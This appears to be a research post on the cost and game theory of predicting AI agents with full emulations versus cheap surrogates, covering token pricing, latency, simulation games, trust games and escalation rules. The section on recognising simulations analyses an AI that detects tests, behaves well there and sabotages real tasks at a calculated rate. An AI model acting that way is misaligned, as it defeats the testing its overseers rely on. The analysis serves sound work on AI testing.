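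The cache also expires after five minutes. At step 50 of the Fable run, rereading the 98,000 earlier tokens from the cache costs 2 cents. If the previous tool call took longer than five minutes, processing and storing them again costs 98 cents. Anthropic sells one-hour storage at twice the input price, which would add 60 cents to the whole run.

A predictor that already has the target's transcript can avoid most of these costs. To forecast only the action at step 50, it needs to read the 100,000 tokens once and generate one response, which costs about 82 cents with Fable. Predicting what the target will do from the beginning costs the full $2.49.

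### Tools and a simulated environment

Anthropic charges 1 cent per web search and 8 cents per hour for running an agent on its managed service. If 20 of the 50 steps are searches and the run takes an hour, these fees add 28 cents. The Fable run then costs $2.77 and the Haiku run 33 cents, so the large model is only about 8 times as expensive as the small one.

Tools also add text to the context. The definitions for Anthropic's browser tools take up about 6,600 tokens, and the agent rereads them at every step. Over 50 steps, that adds 330,000 tokens of reading, which costs about 13 cents for Fable with caching.

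Some actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, are too risky to carry out in a simulation, so the predictor has to invent their results. But a copy of a file system is cheap to run. Anthropic charges 5 cents per hour for a container where an agent can run code, after a free monthly allowance.

Simulating people or websites with another language model can cost more than simulating the target. In the example, the environment produces three times as much text as the agent. Generating all 49 tool results would take 73,500 tokens, which would cost $2.94 at Fable's output price, not counting input. Haiku could write them for 4 cents, but less realistic replies might put even the correct target in an unrealistic situation, as Blandfort and Pawar's invented scenarios did.

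### How many tokens real agents use

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. On average, these tasks took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. When the history gets longer by a similar amount at each step, input grows quadratically, as calculated above, although Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential.

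The cost of one run only roughly predicts the cost of the next. For the same model and problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to thirty times as much in extreme cases. In the expensive runs, the agent viewed and edited the same files more times, and these runs were not reliably more successful.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run, because some models use many more tokens for the same work. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 problems they all solved, so the difference did not come from some models attempting harder problems. A free-running surrogate may therefore take a longer and more expensive path than its target.

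Failed runs also tend to take more tokens to simulate. All the models used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the problems they all solved. The increase was less than 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. One likely reason is that agents don't detect when they can't solve a task, so they keep trying.

The largest expense differs between studies. Bai and colleagues found that cached input cost the most in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. Smékal (2026) found in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that output made up only 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51.1% of the spending.

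Both results fit the cost formula. Output is a smaller share of the tokens in the 50-step example than in Smékal's runs. At K3's prices, output makes up 27% of the example's cost and rereading makes up 52%. Reasoning at length before each action raises the cost of output, while taking many short steps raises the cost of rereading.

### Estimating the cost with one cheap run

Deciding whether a full run is worthwhile requires a rough estimate of how many tokens it will use. A task's apparent difficulty is a weak guide to that number. On 6.7% of the problems that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average problem rated at over an hour.

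Agents also predict their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and estimate its token use before starting the task. The estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

Smékal used a short trial run, or probe, instead. The data came from 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five software tasks. Each task had twelve descriptions, ranging from raw error messages to a ready-made solution. The model worked from each description at three levels of reasoning effort, 15 times per level.

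The method first uses four of the tasks to estimate the relative cost of each combination of description and effort. It then uses one run of the fifth task to set the overall cost level. For example, a run typically cost about 12 cents at the lowest effort and 56 cents at the highest, so if one run of a new task costs 10 cents at the lowest effort, a run at the highest should cost about 48 cents.

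| Probes | Total cost of probes | Median error | Forecasts within 50% of the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% |

The first probe accounts for nearly all the improvement. Extra probes help little because the method assumes that description and effort affect every task in the same way, but cutting a full description down to a short statement of what the user wants raised the cost by 13% on one task and by 115% on another. After one probe, a budget would need to be 1.9 times the forecast to have a 90% chance of covering the actual cost.

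The costs of Smékal's repeated runs had a typical spread (geometric standard deviation) of a factor of 1.34. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, the most expensive of four runs with this spread would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap in Bai and colleagues' larger study.

The method was tested on only five tasks and one model, and K3 solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time, so the method might do worse on tasks where the agent often fails. A low-effort probe also predicts the cost of a full run better than its outcome, because models often choose different tool calls when they skip their usual reasoning, as Ji and colleagues found.

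### Why a simulation may finish too late

At each step, the model takes time D to produce an action and the tool takes time T to carry it out, so a run takes the sum of D + T over all its steps. The steps must run in order because each depends on the result of the last. Extra machines can therefore run more copies at once, but they can't split the steps of a single trajectory among them. A copy that starts at the same time as the target, on the same hardware, will on average finish no sooner than the target does.

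Ye and colleagues estimate that agents take 5 to 30 minutes for a research report and about an hour for a game of chess. Chen and colleagues calculated the length of recorded Terminal-Bench runs, assuming the model takes 10 milliseconds to write each token. The median run lasted 229 seconds (just under four minutes), one in ten took more than 17 minutes, and one in a hundred took more than 7,780 seconds (about two hours and ten minutes).

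In the recorded runs that Chen and colleagues used for training, the 17% of tool calls that lasted at least a second took up 97% of all tool time. A small model that issues the same slow commands waits just as long for the results.

In the 50-step example, the agent takes 250 seconds to write its 25,000 tokens at this speed. If its tools take another 250 seconds, the whole run takes 500. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price for input and output. It could cut the writing to 100 seconds and the whole run to 350. A surrogate that wrote ten times as fast as the target would finish in 275 seconds. No model could finish in less than 250 seconds without changing the tool calls or avoiding the wait for them.

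A predictor can reduce that wait by starting tools early or guessing their results. Knowing the agent's next action in advance helps little. When Chen and colleagues gave their system the correct next action at every step, the median run time fell only from 229 to 220 seconds and the 99th percentile from 7,780 to 7,750. The gain was small because the system could start each command only while the agent was writing it, which saves a few seconds on a command that takes several minutes.

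Reusing results stored from earlier runs reduced the 99th percentile to 5,052 seconds but hardly changed the median time. Combining guessed results with an early start on slow commands, several steps ahead, worked better, cutting the median to 204 seconds and the 99th percentile to 4,449. A copy using these methods could reach the decision before a target that doesn't use them, but giving the copy a head start would be simpler if the predictor knows the task in advance.

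A predictor that can wait for results can save money with batch processing. Anthropic halves its token prices for batched requests, and Kimi charges 60% of its standard price. An agent's 50 steps would need 50 successive batches, so batching suits a predictor that runs many copies of the agent and can advance them all by one step per batch.

### When the target also simulates the predictor

In the example of Alice's savings, Alice can run the AI, but it can't run her. If both agents decide by simulating each other, the first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on without end.

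Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a way to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. The programs can read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's choice against it and copies that choice.

When both players use this program, both cooperate, because the last simulation in the chain cooperates and every level above copies it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.

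A chain contains exactly k runs with probability (1 − ε)^(k−1) · ε, which gives an average of 1/ε runs. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and about 5% of chains are longer than 60. Each of the two players starts its own chain, so the game takes 40 runs on average.

If every run costs as much as the 50-step Fable example, a chain of 20 costs about $50. Each level has to wait for the one below it, so at 229 seconds per run, the chain takes about 76 minutes.

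A higher ε makes the chain shorter but the program easier to exploit. With ε = 0.25, the average falls to 4 runs, but the program cooperates a quarter of the time with an opponent that always defects. Mutual cooperation can still be stable at this value of ε. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With these payoffs, the opponent's average score is highest at q = 1 as long as ε is at most 1/3.

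Running more than one simulation at each level takes far more computation. If each program runs the other twice to better estimate the other's probabilities, every level can have twice as many runs as the one above. The expected total number of runs is then infinite unless ε is greater than 1/2, and with ε that high, an opponent would earn more than 3 points by always defecting.

A surrogate trained on the target's past decisions can avoid the recursion because it forecasts the target's choice without simulating the predictor. It needs only one run, which takes little compute. But the target's choice depends on what it finds when it simulates this particular predictor, and a surrogate trained on the target's games against other opponents may predict that choice incorrectly.

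## When do the stakes justify a full run?

A full run is justified when the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the computing. Suppose Alice can test an AI that would manage her savings with either a $50 full emulation or a fairly good 50-cent surrogate. If 7% of such AIs would steal from her, the full run is the better choice once she has more than about $1,300 at stake. That figure assumes her choice of test doesn't affect how the AI behaves. If the AI's maker can adapt to the test, the same surrogate may be useless no matter how much is at stake.

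### What the answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning the target's choice before making one's own. Let q(b) be the probability that the target chooses b, and u(a, b) the predictor's payoff if it then does a. The value of a perfect simulation is

VoI = Σ q(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ q(b) · u(a, b)

where each maximum is over the predictor's own actions a. The first term is the average payoff of a predictor that sees each choice and picks the best reply. The second is the best average payoff from a single action chosen without knowing.

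If Alice trusts the AI, she gains $25,000 when it cooperates and loses her $100,000 when it defects. Let q be the probability that it defects. Without a simulation, she should trust the AI if q is below 20% and leave the money in the bank if q is above 20%. Below 20%, a simulation saves her $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so it is worth $100,000 × q. Above 20%, it earns her $25,000 whenever the AI would cooperate, so it is worth $25,000 × (1 − q). The value peaks at $20,000 when q is 20%, so Alice should never pay more than that for a simulation.

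*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that this average in money is the usual measure for people who are neutral about risk, while others can use the highest price they should be willing to pay. At 7% defection, a risk-averse Alice would usually pay more than $7,000 for the test, because she would lose only the fee in the 7% of cases where she would otherwise lose $100,000.

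### The trust game

Kovařík and colleagues study what happens when both sides know that such a test is available. Their *simulation game* takes an ordinary two-player game and gives one player an extra action, "simulate". A player who simulates gets the payoff of the best reply to the other player's actual choice, minus a fixed amount for running the simulation. The other player can't tell whether they were simulated.

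In Alice's case, the other player is Bobble, the AI's maker, and simulating costs $7,000. The table lists Alice's payoff first and Bobble's second, in thousands of dollars.

| Alice's action | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Leave the money in the bank | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then trust only a cooperator | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble earns more by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so she leaves her money in the bank and nobody gains. Adding that row doesn't lead to full cooperation. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. Alice could then save $7,000 by trusting Bobble without simulating it, and Bobble would start to defect.

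The game does have a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which both sides randomise. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between two actions. Let p be the probability that Alice simulates, and assume she otherwise trusts the AI. Cooperating always earns Bobble 25, and defecting earns 150 when she doesn't simulate, so

25 = 150(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6

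Alice must be indifferent between trusting and simulating:

25(1 − q) − 100q = 25(1 − q) − 7, which gives q = 7%

Alice earns $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. At 7% defection, the value of information equals the $7,000 cost of the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this value and cost are equal in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time.

In another equilibrium, Alice never simulates. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, the simulation's result is worth at most $7,000 to her, so she leaves her money in the bank without running it, and Bobble has no reason to change. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found a similar problem in many standard models of competing firms. If observing a rival's move costs even a little, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. The first mover regains its advantage if the players are not perfectly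 rational.

### Why a cheaper simulation isn't used more often

One might expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls. In the equilibrium where she simulates, the rate doesn't change.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | $16,250 |
| $1,000 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | $23,750 |
| $50 | 5/6 of the time | 0.05% | about $24,940 |

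Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation, so the price doesn't change how often Alice must simulate to keep it indifferent. A lower price instead reduces how often Bobble defects. If Bobble still defected 7% of the time, Alice would simulate every time, and Bobble would then stop defecting. They reach equilibrium again only when Bobble defects so rarely that the simulation's result is worth no more to Alice than the new price.

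Alice gets the whole benefit of a lower price. She gains $1.25 for each dollar the price falls, because she also loses less to defection, while Bobble earns $25,000 on average at any price below $20,000. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general. As the price changes, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the simulated player's strategy changes in proportion to the price, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium can jump.

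### A surrogate that makes mistakes

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation is always right. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, extend their example to a surrogate that is sometimes wrong.

Suppose the surrogate catches 80% of defectors and wrongly flags 10% of cooperators. Suppose also that 7% of AIs like this one defect whatever Alice does, perhaps because their makers wrote the instructions long before she thought of testing them. Compared with trusting blindly, following the surrogate has two effects:

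- It prevents a $100,000 loss in 5.6% of cases (80% of 7%), which is worth $5,600.
- It costs her a $25,000 profit in 9.3% of cases (10% of 93%), or $2,325.

The surrogate is therefore worth $3,275 before its own cost. A full run is worth $7,000, or $3,725 more. Most of the difference comes from false alarms, because cooperators are much more common than defectors.

The comparison depends heavily on how common defection is. The table gives the value of each test over Alice's best choice without one.

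| AIs that defect | Full run | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 7% | $7,000 | $3,275 | $3,725 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $12,500 | $1,250 | $11,250 |
| 70% | $7,500 | $0 | $7,500 |

A forecast that can't change Alice's decision has no value, however accurate it is. In the first row, only 1% of AIs defect, so 93% of those the surrogate flags are cooperators, and Alice would still do better to trust them. She should follow its warnings only once about 3% of AIs defect. In the last row, even an AI that passes is too likely to be a defector for Alice to trust it.

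If the payoffs scale with Alice's savings, then at a 7% defection rate the surrogate is worth 3.275% of her savings and a full emulation is worth 7%. The surrogate costs $0.50, and the full emulation costs $50, about the price of twenty 50-step runs with a leading model. The table shows her average gain over blind trust after she pays for the test.

| Savings | Surrogate | Full emulation | Best choice |
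|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.17 | −$49.30 | Blind trust |
| $100 | $2.78 | −$43.00 | Surrogate |
| $1,000 | $32.25 | $20.00 | Surrogate |
| $10,000 | $327 | $650 | Full emulation |
| $100,000 | $3,275 | $6,950 | Full emulation |

The surrogate is worth using when the stakes exceed about $15, and full emulation becomes the better choice above about $1,330 ($49.50/0.03725). If a single $2.49 emulation run were enough and the surrogate cost 5 cents, that second threshold would fall to about $65. A better surrogate, with 95% detection and 2% false alarms, would raise the threshold for the $50 emulation to about $6,100.

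### Large, small, urgent and correlated decisions

A correct forecast is worth more when the stakes are higher, but a run takes the same number of tokens whether the agent is managing $100 or $1 million. For a single $1 million decision at the rates above, full emulation is worth about $37,000 more than the surrogate and costs $49.50 more.

Splitting the same million into 10,000 separate decisions of $100 reverses the result. Using the surrogate for each decision gains a total of $27,750 over blind trust, while emulating the target each time loses $430,000.

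The surrogate can be the better choice when time is short, even if the stakes are high. Not counting the cost of the tests, Alice earns an average of $23,250 with a full run and $19,525 with the surrogate. If waiting for the full run adds more than a 16% chance that the offer will expire, she does better with the surrogate. Both averages grow in proportion to her savings, so the 16% threshold is the same at any stakes.

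If the decisions are correlated, repeating the full run wastes money. Suppose 1,000 customers with $100 each are dealing with the same AI under the same instructions, and it will either cooperate with all of them or rob them all. Emulating it separately for each customer costs $50,000, but one $50 emulation shows how the AI will treat all of them, and its stored result is a nearly free surrogate for the other 999 runs. Together, the customers face one $100,000 decision, which is large enough to justify a single full run.

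### When Bobble can respond to the test

The $1,330 threshold no longer applies if Bobble knows how Alice will test its AI and can change the AI's instructions accordingly. Let s be the surrogate's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, and suppose Alice follows it every time. A cooperating AI earns Bobble $25,000 unless there is a false alarm, and a defecting AI earns it $150,000 if the surrogate misses the defection. The surrogate deters defection only if

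(1 − f) × 25 ≥ (1 − s) × 150

When f is 10%, s must be at least 85%. With the 80% surrogate, cooperating earns Bobble $22,500 on average and defecting earns it $30,000, so Bobble would always defect. Alice would expect this and leave her money in the bank. Against AIs whose behaviour was fixed, the same surrogate was worth $3,275.

Raising the stakes doesn't help, because the amount of savings cancels out of the condition. The condition depends on the ratio of what Bobble can earn by defecting to what it can earn by cooperating, which is six here. If the ratio were only three, a detection rate of 70% would be enough.

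If Alice uses a test with no false alarms every time, it needs a detection rate of 5/6. A perfect simulation catches every defector, so running it five times in six gives Bobble the same chance of being caught.

A surrogate with 95% detection and 10% false alarms deters Bobble, but it leaves more defection than a full run. In equilibrium, Alice uses it 89% of the time and Bobble defects about 2.6% of the time, even if the surrogate is free. A false alarm costs her a $25,000 profit, so using the surrogate on a cooperator costs her $2,500 on average, and she will use it only if defection is common enough to offset that loss. She earns about $21,800 on average, compared with $24,940 with the $50 emulation. Bobble also loses from false alarms. It earns about $22,800 instead of $25,000, so it has a reason to help Alice run the full emulation.

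Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observation removes the advantage of moving first. In Alice's case, the argument would be that if she were certain Bobble would cooperate, she would dismiss every warning as an error, so Bobble could defect safely. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replied that his result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the noise-free result. The 2.6% above works in the same way, since Bobble defects just often enough for Alice to take warnings seriously. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

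### When the AI chooses at random

The trust game also assumes that Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, including the result of any random draw. Without the target's random seed, even an exact copy reveals only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limitation can eliminate the benefit of simulating.

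Their argument, with Alice's payoffs, is that Bobble can replace an AI that always cooperates with one that cooperates only slightly more than 80% of the time, which is just enough to make trusting it profitable. If Alice simulates this AI, she learns the probability and still trusts it, because she has already spent the $7,000. But she gains almost nothing on average, which doesn't cover the fee. She is therefore better off not simulating, and the only equilibrium left is the one where she leaves her money in the bank.

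Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove a similar result for any game in which the target sees the simulator's move before making its own. In these games, learning the target's probabilities adds no equilibrium that is better for both sides.

The result changes if Alice has a cautious option between full trust and none. In the paper's example, full trust earns each side $20,000 if the AI cooperates and costs Alice $100,000 if it defects. The cautious option earns each side $10,000 and puts only $25,000 at risk. If the AI cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers the cautious option, which pays the AI's owner less. This gives the owner a reason to have the AI cooperate about 88% of the time. At that rate, full trust still earns Alice a profit on average. If simulation is cheap enough, both sides can gain from it.

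These results assume that, after seeing the simulation, Alice accepts any profitable deal. If she could credibly commit to refusing every AI that cooperates less than 99% of the time, Bobble would have a reason to meet that standard.

### When simulation makes things worse

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a simulation that uses few enough resources can benefit both players in games where the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, it can hurt either player or both.

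In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. One example is a guessing game in which the target picks a number and pays the simulator for guessing it. Without simulation, the target nearly always wins if the range of numbers is large, but a simulator that can see the number always wins.

The simulator can also be the one who loses. The table gives the simulator's payoff and then the target's.

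| Simulator's action | Target plays left | Target plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the target always does better by playing left, so the simulator plays down and gets 2, while the target gets 1. If the target expects to be simulated, it can play right, knowing that the simulator's best reply is up. The target then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1, which leaves the simulator worse off than if it were unable to simulate. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium, and if someone pays the simulator to simulate, it is the only equilibrium.

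Tauman and Barrachina find something similar in *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence*, which models a firm that spies on a monopolist before deciding whether to enter its market. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits from perfect spying and the spying firm prefers a less accurate system. If only the spying firm knows the accuracy, the result reverses.

Cheap simulation hurts both sides when cooperation depends on a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them protects their share with a four-letter password. The other partner would go to prison for a wrong guess, so without simulation they don't try. Cheap simulation would reveal the password, so the partner who relies on it refuses to join and both earn nothing. If the simulation revealed only the probability of each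 choice, a randomly chosen password would stay secret.

It can even be best for simulation to carry a moderate penalty, deducted from the simulator's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues let the target choose between the guessing game and the joint business. With no penalty, the target fears theft and stays out. If the penalty is too high for simulation to be worth using, the simulator fears the guessing game, which it would nearly always lose, and stays out. At a penalty of 101, just above the 100 that the simulator could gain by stealing, the target chooses the joint business more than 99% of the time. The simulator then averages about 100 and the target about 75.

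### When the AI can recognise a simulation

A full run catches a defector only if the AI behaves in the simulation as it would in reality. Suppose Bobble's AI recognises a simulation with probability r, cooperates when it does, and defects otherwise. Even if Alice simulates every time, defecting earns Bobble 150r on average, compared with 25 for cooperating. The simulation therefore stops deterring Bobble once r exceeds 1/6. By this calculation, which again extends the original game, a full run that the AI recognises a fifth of the time deters Bobble no better than the 80% surrogate.

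Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through a case with many tests. A company gives a coding AI 1,000 test tasks and uses it for 10,000 real ones only if it finds no sabotage in the tests. The AI gains only from sabotaging real tasks. If it can't tell the two apart, it must sabotage both at the same rate p, so it does best by maximising

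(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

The AI's best sabotage rate is 1 in 1,001. At that rate it has about a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten real tasks. The tests catch most such AIs and limit how much the rest can sabotage. If the AI could always recognise a test, it would pass every time and could sabotage all 10,000 real tasks.

An AI that only sometimes recognizes whether it is being tested can undermine testing nearly as much as one that always does. If real tasks often contain something that no test could contain, the AI can behave well until it sees such a sign and then defect. An AI that does this will pass every test, so running more of them won't help. If the signs appear mainly in tests, the AI may defect whenever it sees none, because their absence suggests that the task is real. A sufficiently realistic test can then catch it.

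*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI must also have no memory of earlier simulations. An AI that knows it has already been tested can conclude that the next run is real. A fresh copy with no record of earlier runs meets this condition, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks may not.

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that only one side can simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who observe simulations of their game together, without knowing whether they are in a simulation, and proves that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly. Finally, the trust game assumes that Alice has the right program. Bobble could show her an honest AI's code and then deploy a different AI, in which case even a perfect emulation would predict the wrong agent.

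## How can a few full runs be combined with many cheap ones?

A predictor facing 10,000 small decisions can run a surrogate for each one and a full copy only occasionally, since emulating the agent every time can use more resources than it saves. With a good surrogate, this can cut the resources needed to measure the agent's average behaviour by about two thirds. The predictor can also reserve full runs for cases where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain or suggests that rare misconduct is likely.

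### Correcting the surrogate's average

Suppose a supplier wants to know what share of its next 10,000 invoices a customer's agent will approve.

1. The supplier runs a surrogate on all 10,000 invoices, and it approves 70%.
2. It picks 100 of them at random and runs a full copy of the agent on those. The copy approves 66, while the surrogate approved 74 of the same 100.
3. The surrogate approved 8 percentage points too many in the sample, so the supplier lowers the 70% to 62%.

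The 100 full runs alone would have given an estimate of 66%. But the surrogate approved a larger share of invoices in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sampled invoices were unusually easy to approve.

In general, let Ȳₙ be the average result of n full runs, X̄ₙ the surrogate's average in the same n situations, and X̄_N its average in all N situations. The estimate is

Ȳₙ + β(X̄_N − X̄ₙ)

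The example used β = 1. Statisticians call the surrogate's result a control variate. For any β fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is badly biased. With the best β, its variance is

σ²((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N)

where σ² is the variance of the target's results and ρ is their correlation with the surrogate's. If surrogate runs are so cheap that N can be enormous, the second term disappears. The variance is then 1 − ρ² times that of n full runs alone. At a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 0.19, so 19 full runs do the work of 100.

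Surrogate runs usually cost something. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give a formula for the saving when the predictor divides its budget in the best way. If a surrogate run costs c and a full run C, the combination needs this fraction of the budget for full runs alone:

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c/C))²

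| Correlation | Free surrogate | Surrogate costs 1/50 | Surrogate costs 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 88% | 109% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 66% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 32% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 20% | 42% |

The last two columns correspond to the earlier 50-step run, without and with tool fees. At a correlation of 0.9 and without tool fees, about 25 full runs and 360 surrogate runs together give the same precision as 100 full runs, and cost about $80 instead of $249. Where the table shows 109%, the predictor should use only full runs.

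A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach. If the target and the surrogate each approve half of all invoices, they must agree on 95% of them. At 80% agreement the correlation is 0.6, and it takes 64 full runs to match the precision of 100, even if the surrogate uses no compute. Consistent errors do no harm, though. A surrogate that always did the opposite of the target would have no fidelity, but it would work perfectly here because its correlation would be −1.

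Randomness in the target also lowers the correlation. Suppose the target approves half of the invoices with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Decisions from one run of an exact copy would have a correlation of only 0.64 with the target's decisions. A surrogate that returned the correct probabilities would have a correlation of 0.8, so using a surrogate's probabilities is better than using a single sampled choice.

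### From engineering to language models

Engineers developed this method for simulations of things like airflow, where a detailed model can take too long to run thousands of times. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, explain that using surrogate models speeds up the computation, while keeping the detailed model guarantees accuracy. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model.

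Researchers now combine a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones to evaluate language models. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated how often Gemini 1.5 Flash would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. The expensive measurement was the majority verdict from ten Gemini evaluations. The surrogate was Gemma 3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Combining the two gave a typical error of five percentage points for about 40% of what it would have cost to reach that error with Gemini alone.

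They used Gemini more often on comparisons where Gemma's estimated uncertainty was higher. To keep the estimate unbiased, they gave every comparison some chance of being sent to Gemini and weighted each correction by the inverse of that chance, so a correction from a comparison with a 10% chance counted ten times. This worked only slightly better than choosing comparisons at random, because Gemma's estimated uncertainty varied little.

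A more expensive surrogate isn't always better. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate which of two chatbots people preferred. Pro's verdicts correlated with people's no better than Flash's did, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. In another test, the surrogates were versions of Pro that stopped reasoning after 125 to 500 words. Shorter reasoning worked best on small budgets and longer reasoning on large ones.

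*HERO* (2026) uses test data from a model's earlier versions to improve estimates for the current one, which could help predict an agent that has just changed.

### Escalating uncertain cases

The supplier can't tell from an average whether the agent will approve a particular invoice. To predict that, it can run the surrogate first and use a full run only if the surrogate has low confidence or a mistake would be expensive. Most of the surrogate's predictions then go unchecked, unlike in speculative decoding, where the target model checks every guess and no accuracy is lost.

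Let p be the surrogate's estimate of its own chance of being right, C the cost of a full run and L the loss from a mistake. If a full run always gives the right answer, it is worth paying for when (1 − p)L > C, or

p < 1 − C/L

A cheap model's prediction can be accepted when its estimated chance of being right is above a threshold, and checked with a full run otherwise. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a full run to the cost of a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study models that can refer a decision to a person, and prove that this threshold minimises expected cost if the model's estimates are accurate. If a full run costs $2.49, the threshold is 75% when a mistake costs $10, 97.5% when it costs $100 and 99.975% when it costs $10,000.

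The rule fails when the surrogate is confidently wrong. If its stated confidence is 98% but it is right only 80% of the time, and a mistake costs $100, the predictor loses an average of $20 per decision to save $2.49. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition they tested, which included loan approvals and content moderation. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to apply the rule. It almost always chose correctly when given the likely accuracy of its prediction, but only about 84% of the time without that figure, so knowing the accuracy is evidently harder than applying the threshold.

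Running the surrogate several times and checking whether its answers agree doesn't solve the problem, because a surrogate can give the same wrong answer every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) found that disagreement was still a useful warning on school mathematics problems, where a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one about 87% of the time. But on an artificial arithmetic test, a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations in the question worked just as well.

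Repeated surrogate runs can also cancel the savings. If the predictor runs the surrogate k times per decision and escalates a share r of decisions to a full run, it saves money only if a full run costs more than k/(1 − r) times as much as a surrogate run. With ten runs and 30% escalation, that threshold is about 14.3. In the earlier example with tool fees, a full run cost only about 8 times as much, so emulating the target every time would be cheaper.

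A surrogate can have low confidence in a forecast that full runs can't improve. If the target approves a certain invoice 60% of the time, an accurate surrogate will forecast approval with only 60% confidence, which may trigger a full run. But that forecast is already as accurate as the target's randomness allows. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule escalates to the larger model only when the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the extra computation. They also show that confidence alone can be a poor guide when outcomes are noisy or when the larger model is better only on certain kinds of case.

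A less accurate surrogate may work better for this purpose if it is better at detecting its own errors. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B did relatively poorly on its own but worked best as the first stage, because it was better at checking its own answers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared pairs of small and large models on educational assessment. The Claude pair came close to the large model's accuracy while escalating only 7% of cases. The Gemini pair cut costs by 81% but remained less accurate, probably because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

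Full runs on a random sample of cases where the surrogate is confident can reveal hidden errors. If the surrogate is wrong in 5% of these cases, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An opponent that adapts requires more frequent checks. If Bobble builds an AI that Alice's surrogate confidently misjudges as honest, only a random full run will catch it. By the earlier calculation for the trust game, Alice would need to run the full copy five times out of six to deter Bobble.

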